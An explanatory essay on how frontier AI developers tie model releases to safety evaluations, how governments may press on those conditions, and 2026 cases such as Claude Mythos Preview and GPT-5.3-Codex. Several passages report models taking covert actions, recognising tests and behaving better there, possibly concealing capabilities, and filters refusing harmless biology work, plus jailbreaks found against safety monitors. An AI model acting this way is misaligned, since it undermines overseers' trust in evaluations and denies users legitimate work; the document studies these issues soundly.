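# Release conditions for frontier AI models, and whether governments can override them

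## What does it mean to tie a model's release to a safety evaluation?

A release condition is an AI developer's rule that it will not release a model until a stated test result or safeguard is in place. Developers of the most capable models began publishing these rules in 2023 out of concern about catastrophes from AI help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that people can no longer control. The rules are part of longer published documents, generally called safety frameworks, that explain how a developer will test for severe risks and what it will do about the results. These documents have titles such as Responsible Scaling Policy or Preparedness Framework. The promises were voluntary at first, and the company that makes a promise usually also runs the tests and judges the outcome.

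### What the tests measure

Safety frameworks apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A single model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the science for policymakers, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A model gets its abilities from training, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Because these abilities aren't programmed by hand, the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do. Anyone who gets a copy of the weights can run and retrain the model without the developer.

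A dangerous-capability evaluation is an experiment of this kind that concerns a severe harm. Testers try to establish whether the model has the knowledge or skill to cause it, for example by breaking into a well-defended computer network or guiding a beginner through making a pathogen. A test score cannot establish how likely someone is to misuse that ability or how much damage would follow.

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the subject, describes the ideal experiment for measuring whether a model helps people make weapons. Determined people with no relevant expertise would get time, money, basic equipment and the model, and would try to produce and release a particular weapon. A control group would get everything except the model, and testers would compare how often each group succeeded. Nobody can run this experiment because it would mean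 making and releasing real weapons, so testers use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks that pose the same difficulties with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert advise beginners over a chat channel, note where the advice mattered most, and later check whether a model's advice is as good. The cheapest substitute, and the most common in 2024, is a set of questions strictly easier than the real task.

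A model's failure on easy questions is reassuring because a model that fails them can hardly replace an expert adviser, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Evaluations are therefore useful mostly for ruling out danger, and the release decision becomes hard when a developer can no longer do so. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

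A model will score too low on an evaluation if testers prompt it badly or give it no tools, and too high if its training data contained similar problems. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently during tests, which makes it harder to trust a result that shows no dangerous ability. One partial remedy, described by the Carnegie Endowment, is a buffer that requires safeguards once tests suggest a model is close to having a dangerous ability, before it clearly has it.

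### The if-then commitment

Most release conditions are if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, the developer must have the required safeguards in place before release, and will delay the release until they are. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in the safety framework, that triggers required safeguards or a halt. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as refusal training, misuse filters, restricted access or protection of the model's files.

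In the Carnegie Endowment's worked example, the capability is advising a malicious user well enough to give them a substantial chance of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model has this capability, the developer may offer it only where a determined user reliably fails to extract such advice. The developer may also store the weights only where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them, because a thief could retrain the model to undo its refusals. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even store it.

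Capability tests show whether the "if" condition has been met. For the "then", developers can use red teams, people who attack the safeguards as a real adversary would, and accept the safeguards only when the attack fails. Bengio and colleagues warn that safeguards may still have flaws when a red team finds none, particularly if the team had limited access or resources. They add that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders mostly depend on the system card, a report the developer publishes with a model, giving its safety test results and the decisions based on them. An independent audit would go further by checking whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, but Bengio and colleagues found no standardised audits of that kind.

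Much of the appeal of the if-then form is political. People who expect dangerous models very soon can sign the same commitment as people who think they will never arrive, because the first group expects it to lead to real safeguards and the second expects little more than the cost of some testing. This agreement leaves the tests to settle their dispute. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the safeguards are never triggered, and the developer can release the model without violating the commitment.

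### From the first frameworks to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* dates the company's first policy to 19 September 2023. The policy's most notable part was a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever Anthropic's ability to build models outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A week later, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR said a good policy would identify the test results that make further scaling unsafe and the protections needed to contain the risk. It would also specify when to test, commit the developer to pause if protections fell short, and let outsiders check that all this happened. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

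METR also recognised that a cautious developer might stop while a reckless competitor carried on. It therefore suggested an exception that would, in some scenarios, let a developer continue if rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other remedies. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. In this scheme, governments are bodies that developers lobby, inform and work with.

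The idea became an international pledge at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), names sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In the extreme, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The text lets them change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly, and it sets no penalty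 for breaking the commitments.

Four more companies joined later. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve developers with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) still counts twelve. According to METR's index of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

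Not every published framework contains a release condition. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks it reviewed and conditions for halting development in eight.

### Release conditions, use restrictions and refusals

News reports and company statements often fail to distinguish between three promises that work quite differently. A model might be able to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and write the code to exploit it. The hospital's security staff could use this ability to fix the flaw, or a criminal gang to hold the hospital to ransom.

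A release condition is a developer's promise not to release a model with a particular dangerous ability until specified safeguards work. For a model that can write attack code, for instance, the condition might be that misuse filters block requests for such code and a red team has failed to get around them. The promise binds the developer and takes effect before any customer has access. Customers are not party to it and may never learn that it delayed the product.

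A use restriction is a limit, set in a contract or usage policy, on what a customer may do with a model already released to it. For example, the customer might agree to use the model to probe only networks whose owners have given permission. With a use restriction, the customer makes the promise and the developer has to enforce it by monitoring use, closing accounts or going to court. Enforcement is hardest when the developer cannot see what the customer is doing, such as when the customer runs the model on its own closed network.

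Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for working attack code, without needing a contract. But the model may refuse a hospital's security staff as well as a criminal gang, and users can get around refusals. Bengio and colleagues describe users who obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and researchers who defeat safeguards with simple modifications to the model.

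These promises are easy to confuse, partly because a developer may rely on one to keep another. The safeguards that a release condition requires often include refusals, and a developer may also count its usage policy and its vetting of customers. If a government agency asks for a version of the hospital-hacking model without the refusals, and the developer cleared the model for release only because the refusals worked, then the altered version has never met the release condition, even though the request looks like a negotiation over product features. The developer would need other safeguards, such as tight control over who can use the model, to make up the difference. By contrast, the developer could remove a contract clause that forbids the agency to use the model for mass surveillance without affecting any condition about cyberattacks. Pressure on a use restriction affects a release condition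 only if the developer relied on that restriction when it judged the model safe to release.

### Training, internal use, limited release and general release

A model passes through several stages on its way to the public, and a release condition can apply at any of them.

During training, a condition can require the developer to stop until it has better security. METR gives two reasons for acting this early. A thief could steal the weights of a half-finished model, and developers can detect and address some problems, such as a model that deceives them about its aims, only while training is under way. The next stage is internal use, when the developer's staff and automated systems work with a model that no outsider has seen. Under METR's 2023 proposal, a developer that could not prevent users inside or outside the company from getting help with bioweapons would have to hold the model back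 even from internal use. The same caution applies to the hospital-hacking model, since a careless or disloyal employee could do harm with it before its release.

Limited release gives access only to chosen customers. A developer might offer the model to vetted security teams for some months so that they can fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. General release opens the model to anyone. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still watch for misuse, add filters or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, however, it can never recall them, so a release condition can only be enforced before publication.

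The wording of a condition determines which of these stages it covers. A developer that has promised only to withhold general release can still supply the model privately to a single agency without breaking that promise, regardless of the test results.

### Government as customer, regulator and holder of emergency powers

The Seoul signatories agreed to take input from their home governments, as appropriate, on where to set thresholds, and to share with those governments details too sensitive to publish. None of the eight numbered paragraphs that AGORA reproduces covers the case of a home government that wants a safeguard removed. A government can act in three roles when it presses a developer, and it has different means in each.

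When a government buys a model, it can negotiate the terms with the developer. For example, it can ask for an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets it use the model for anything the law permits, even uses that the developer's own policy forbids. The developer can refuse, but the government can then buy from someone else.

As a regulator, a government sets general rules for all developers of a certain kind. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In the European Union, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Both examples strengthen promises of caution, but a legislature could also forbid developers to impose certain limits.

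A government can use emergency or national-security powers to single out one company and act quickly, sometimes on evidence that it keeps secret. One such power is the supply chain risk designation, a formal US government finding that a supplier endangers national security. It lets an agency exclude the supplier's products and bar contractors from using them in the agency's work. An agency that can't get the terms it wants as a customer may be tempted to use such a power, in which case a developer that refuses to sell loses far more than one contract.

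In 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove limits on the use of its model Claude, while the Commerce Department forced a released model offline. A forced withdrawal overrides a developer's decision to release a model, but it does not make the developer break a release condition, because such a condition is only a promise to hold a model back. The Pentagon's demand was more worrying because it sought fewer limits. However, it concerned use restrictions on a model that Anthropic had already released, so anyone who cites the dispute as evidence about release conditions has to argue for the connection. The same leverage might work just as well on a safeguard that a framework requires, or a developer might find it easier to refuse to give way on a failed safety test than on its views about how a government should use a working product.

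## How does a safety framework turn test results into a release decision?

Most published frameworks follow a similar sequence. The developer chooses which dangers to look for and sets a threshold for each. When a model is ready, staff test it, judge whether it has crossed a threshold, add safeguards and weigh the risk that remains. Someone senior then approves or refuses the release, and the company publishes an account of its reasoning.

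Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a good guide to this sequence because it names the people responsible. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic was still applying it in November. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 edition) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 edition) follow much the same steps but tie release more firmly to the thresholds.

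### Choosing the dangers and setting the thresholds

Anthropic has thresholds in four areas: help with known or novel kinds of chemical or biological weapons (two separate areas), AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and automated research. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind covers similar dangers and adds large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. A danger that has no threshold triggers nothing. For example, Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the ability to break into a hospital's network would not make a model cross one. Anthropic does test for such skills and restrict them, but it makes those decisions separately from its thresholds.

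Most thresholds describe an ability in words. A model reaches Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. No test measures either ability directly, so someone has to decide how much help is "significant" and when a model is as good as the specialist.

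Anthropic has tried to be more exact about automated AI research. It considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress, which Anthropic defines as doubling the normal rate. If the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their algorithms each triple in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

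Anthropic has to compare the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant AI help, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic has revised this definition twice in 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

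### Testing the model and judging the result

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback. Its first policy relied on tests specified in advance. Since October 2024 the policy has instead required an argument about how a model's abilities compare with the thresholds, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or prove too cautious. Version 3.4 of the policy does not list in detail the evaluations that will decide this comparison. That is reasonable while test methods keep changing, but it leaves outsiders without a fixed standard for checking the company's conclusion.

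Employees at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have to interpret the test results. OpenAI staff write up the evidence on a model's abilities for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of safety leaders. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with alert levels meant to flag a model before it becomes dangerous.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research was disputed in the autumn of 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had reported in August that leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, the testing organisation, then examined an unredacted copy of that report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated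 a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report's figures, according to Zinner, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

METR also ran a wider investigation, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That range is consistent with Anthropic either having crossed the threshold or not. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read her colleagues' report and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

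On 10 November Anthropic announced in a US securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy lets Anthropic act on either an observed or an expected doubling.

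A forecast can trigger safeguards before the danger arrives, but outsiders need to see the evidence behind it to check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that full disclosure could show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risk METR was worried about.

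### Adding safeguards and weighing the remaining risk

For models that reach CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of protections it calls ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. These include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for weapons-related content. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, monitors for misuse and protects the model's weights against theft. For models that reach CB-2, it promises protections at least as strong over a wider set of uses, and says it will give policymakers recommendations about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

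The developer then has to find out whether the safeguards work. Anthropic published a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) that would do at least as well as the outsiders it pays, combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026. The company compared an automated red-teaming system with the results of bounty programmes that ran against its biological weapons classifiers from April to September, but even a system that matches or beats those results can miss flaws.

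Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses how much risk remains from each threat after safeguards. The company must explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk. If it argues that rivals' models would create much of the danger anyway, it must also compare its models' abilities and safeguards with those of its rivals and describe what it has done to press for regulation. Anthropic can release a model without waiting for the next report. It publishes a system card with the model, and a separate risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

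These frameworks do not set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. OpenAI asks whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind asks for a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company decides how much risk to accept on everyone else's behalf, even if its argument is careful and well supported.

### Who can approve or stop a release

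At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out its safety policy, make the final decision on the risk assessment and the release plans that depend on it. They then send the Risk Report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The report needs both bodies' approval only if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The trust can demand an external review and must approve the choice of reviewer, but the policy does not give it a general veto over releases.

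The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. If a government customer asked for a model without its usual filters, the officer could object before Anthropic signed. However, the officer is an Anthropic employee, and the company's chief executive shares the final say on releases.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model. The company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the process. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body must judge the safety case adequate before general release. Outside testers can influence these decisions by criticising the evidence, but none of the three frameworks lets them stop a release.

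Published Risk Reports give the public some means of checking Anthropic's conclusions. If Anthropic redacts a report, it must disclose that it has done so and share the full text with at least 200 employees. It must also arrange an external review, even if the trust does not ask for one, when the report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from properly assessing the company's conclusions. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were right. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

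### What the companies promise to withhold

Anthropic's current policy restricts releases less than its list of thresholds suggests. The company separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let Anthropic deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or had the required safeguards, though it also allowed interim measures. In version 3.4, Anthropic firmly promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that cross the automated research threshold.

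In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It would then delay development and release until it had a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic would delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs. In other cases, such as a close race with a competitor that can't make a strong safety argument, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay but says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

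The determination of November 2026 did not change this. The plan for that threshold calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment assessments and better attacks on the company's own safeguards, but not for withholding a model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic later adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's measures voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise over time.

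OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and requires an approved safety case before general release of a model that reaches one.

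Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 rules out releasing a model at its High risk level and calls for a stop to development at Critical. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, from the same month, commits the company not to deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relies partly on numerical test results. For example, the company's models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests about dangerous subjects.

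| Company and edition | Threshold | What the company promises | Does it promise to withhold the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | CB-1 | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Promises safeguards; no separate ban on release |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | CB-2 | Equally strong protections over more uses; advice to policymakers | Promises safeguards; no separate ban on release |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI able to sabotage in high-stakes settings | Report on abilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | No; expects to meet its industry standard but gives no guarantee |
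| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated research | Security research, logs, alignment tests, external review | Only in two competitive situations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Adequate safeguards before deployment | Yes, with an exception linked to rivals |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | Adequate safeguards during development too | Yes, and development can also stop |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical Capability Level | Approved safety case | Yes, for general release |
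| Meta, February 2025 | High | Restrict access and reduce the risk | Yes, "do not release" |
| Meta, February 2025 | Critical | Stop development and restrict access to a few experts | Yes |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Critical capability threshold | Appropriate safeguards before deployment | Yes |
| xAI, August 2025 | Numerical limits on test results | Keep results within the limits | A criterion for deployment |

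Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026 alone, so the 2025 texts in the table are best read as records of what the policies said at the time. Even the firmest wording depends on terms such as "adequate" and "appropriate", so a company that promises never to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards can still release it by deciding that the safeguards are adequate.

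### An example: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic based the CB-2 judgment largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5's results on the chemical and biological tests differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1's, and it had several of the same weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. These weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce human experts.

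The comparison is sensible, but it carries over any error in the earlier verdict. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had expressed some uncertainty about whether CB-2 was out of reach. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable for general use with extra filters for biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* contrasts this with Opus 5, which Anthropic launched under looser restrictions because it was less able to exploit software vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Biology researchers blocked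 by the filters can apply for vetted access, and the company planned to expand a similar program for security professionals.

On the remaining risks, the system card reports that Anthropic found no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities and no critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic judged the model far from able to replace its researchers, and its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of progress due to AI. It kept its August assessment that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators who tested the model before release.

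Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer, without the additional safeguards that customers' versions have. In that test, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic's judgment that the model was safe to release therefore depended on safeguards outside the model, and removing them for a particular customer would change the basis for that judgment.

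The verdict on CB-2 may have mattered less. If Opus 5.5 had reached that threshold, Anthropic's plan would have required ASL-3 protections over an expanded set of uses, work on specific threats, and advice to policymakers. Anthropic was already applying expanded biological safeguards. As the policy is worded, a CB-2 finding would probably have brought more scrutiny and perhaps stricter filters, but would not necessarily have prevented the release.

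### Scoring twelve frameworks

The gaps in these texts are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. The paper gives each company a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement.

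Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. To check whether the standard was unrealistic, Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best performer on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the hypothetical company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Most companies could therefore improve considerably by adopting provisions their competitors already have.

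Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Plans for AI systems that escape human control were also thin, and often only described future research. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail. The assessors found that many major decisions, including whether to pause development, were qualified with phrases such as "may consider", and it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto.

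Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from actual practice, so a low score does not prove that a company behaves recklessly. They acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement. They also used a standard from industries with decades of experience, including long records of accidents to learn from. The assessment predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so its 34% does not apply to version 3.4. When a company states neither its risk tolerance nor who can veto a decision, outsiders struggle to establish whether it has broken its promise. This finding matters most for release conditions, and it depends less on the exact scores.

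### How much weight can the tests bear?

A clearer framework would still depend on the quality of the tests, and testers can miss an ability through ordinary mistakes. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought these omissions were unlikely to have seriously distorted the results. It had also promised a margin of safety equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but found that it could not confidently measure such a margin with its methods.

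A more troubling problem is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They tested OpenAI's reasoning models for covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that a user needed. They then trained the models to read and reason about a set of principles against deception before acting. The share of test runs in which o3 took covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

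The trained models also reasoned more often about whether they were in a test. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers altered the models' written reasoning to make them more or less aware of being tested. The more aware the models were, the less often they acted covertly. The training may still have improved the models' conduct in real use, but part of the measured improvement came from recognising the test. A developer that released a model based on the lower rate of covert actions would risk overestimating how honest it would be with customers.

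Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models notice evaluations more often than it believes. Noticing an evaluation most directly affects tests of conduct, but it could also affect tests of ability if a model deliberately performed badly. Anthropic therefore separately assesses whether its models could conceal what they can do.

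Some tests become too easy as models improve. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Testers can tell that such a model is highly capable, but they can't say with confidence whether it could work alone for two days or two weeks, so a threshold in that range would be very hard to apply.

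Developers therefore make more decisions because they cannot rule a danger out. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier automated research threshold, and that this took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. The exact verdict matters less in such cases, because the developer takes the precaution whether or not it concludes that the model crossed the threshold.

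Defenders of precautionary thresholds argue that they exist for such cases. If a company waits for proof that its model could help build a biological weapon, that proof might come from an attack. It can instead add filters while the evidence is ambiguous and remove them if better tests show they are unnecessary. METR's reviewers could also believe that Anthropic had perhaps crossed its research threshold and still judge the immediate risk low, because the threshold was an early warning. On this view, uncertain tests are enough to justify precautions, even if they could never establish that a model is safe.

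This is a good argument for filters, which a company can adjust at a moderate but real cost. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work. It continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A long delay to a major model costs a company far more than an overcautious filter, so the company has a much stronger reason to resolve doubts in favour of release.

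The argument also works only if doubt consistently counts as a reason for caution. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities and applied the safeguards. It acknowledged uncertainty about CB-2 in Mythos 5.1 and automated research in Mythos 5.2, but concluded that neither model had reached the relevant threshold. The evidence may well have justified the different verdicts. But the policy has no general rule for how much doubt is enough to treat a threshold as reached, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to decide that too.

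## Have these conditions ever held a model back?

Developers held back or restricted several frontier models in 2026. GPT-6 Astra is the only one whose developer clearly attributed the delay to its published framework. OpenAI began releasing that model 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public for longer, but said its policy had not required this. OpenAI faces an allegation that it ignored its framework when it released an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

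### Claude Mythos Preview

While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, the company set aside 24 hours to check whether it might damage internal systems, which it had never done before. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. In tests, the model found zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, and exploited them without human help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that the model completed a network attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

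On 7 April Anthropic published a system card for the model and announced that it would not release the model generally. Through Project Glasswing, it let organisations that maintain important software use the model, on terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work.

Anthropic added in a footnote that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the ability that worried the company most could not trigger a safeguard. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the policy's thresholds for novel weapons or automated research, though it was less confident about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. It applied its usual kind of filters against known biological weapons, and judged that the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone.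 Under the policy, Anthropic could probably have put Mythos Preview on general sale in April.

It is odd for a safety framework to leave out the one danger serious enough to keep Anthropic's best model off the market. A defender of the policy could reply that it is meant for the very worst catastrophes, and that Anthropic sensibly dealt with a different danger by other means. But the omission meant that no published rule governed when the restriction would end, so Anthropic could have lifted it the following week without breaking a promise.

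The restriction ended in June, when Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. A small number of trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5. The public got Claude Fable 5, a filtered version in the same class as Mythos Preview but without the abilities that had led Anthropic to withhold that model. The Commerce Department later forced Fable 5 offline.

Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later described this as a four-month delay. He was counting from February, when Anthropic had already trained a model of this class, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). The public waited about two months after the April announcement. Some of the time before the announcement would have gone on testing that any new model needs, so four months is a generous estimate of how long safety concerns alone held the model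 back.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the company's thresholds on hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications with real flaws, and complete attacks on an imitation network. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was High but could not rule it out.

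To meet its framework's condition for High models, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, ran a monitor over its conversations, and required frequent users of its riskier cyber functions to verify their identity. Outside attackers then spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat the monitor and found six universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that worked on all of a set of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about 10 hours. OpenAI promised to fix the attackers' jailbreaks but decided that they should not block the release, because other safeguards remained in place.

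The public dispute was about a different set of safeguards, which protect against a model that itself behaves deceptively or sabotages research. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for any model with High cyber capability and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

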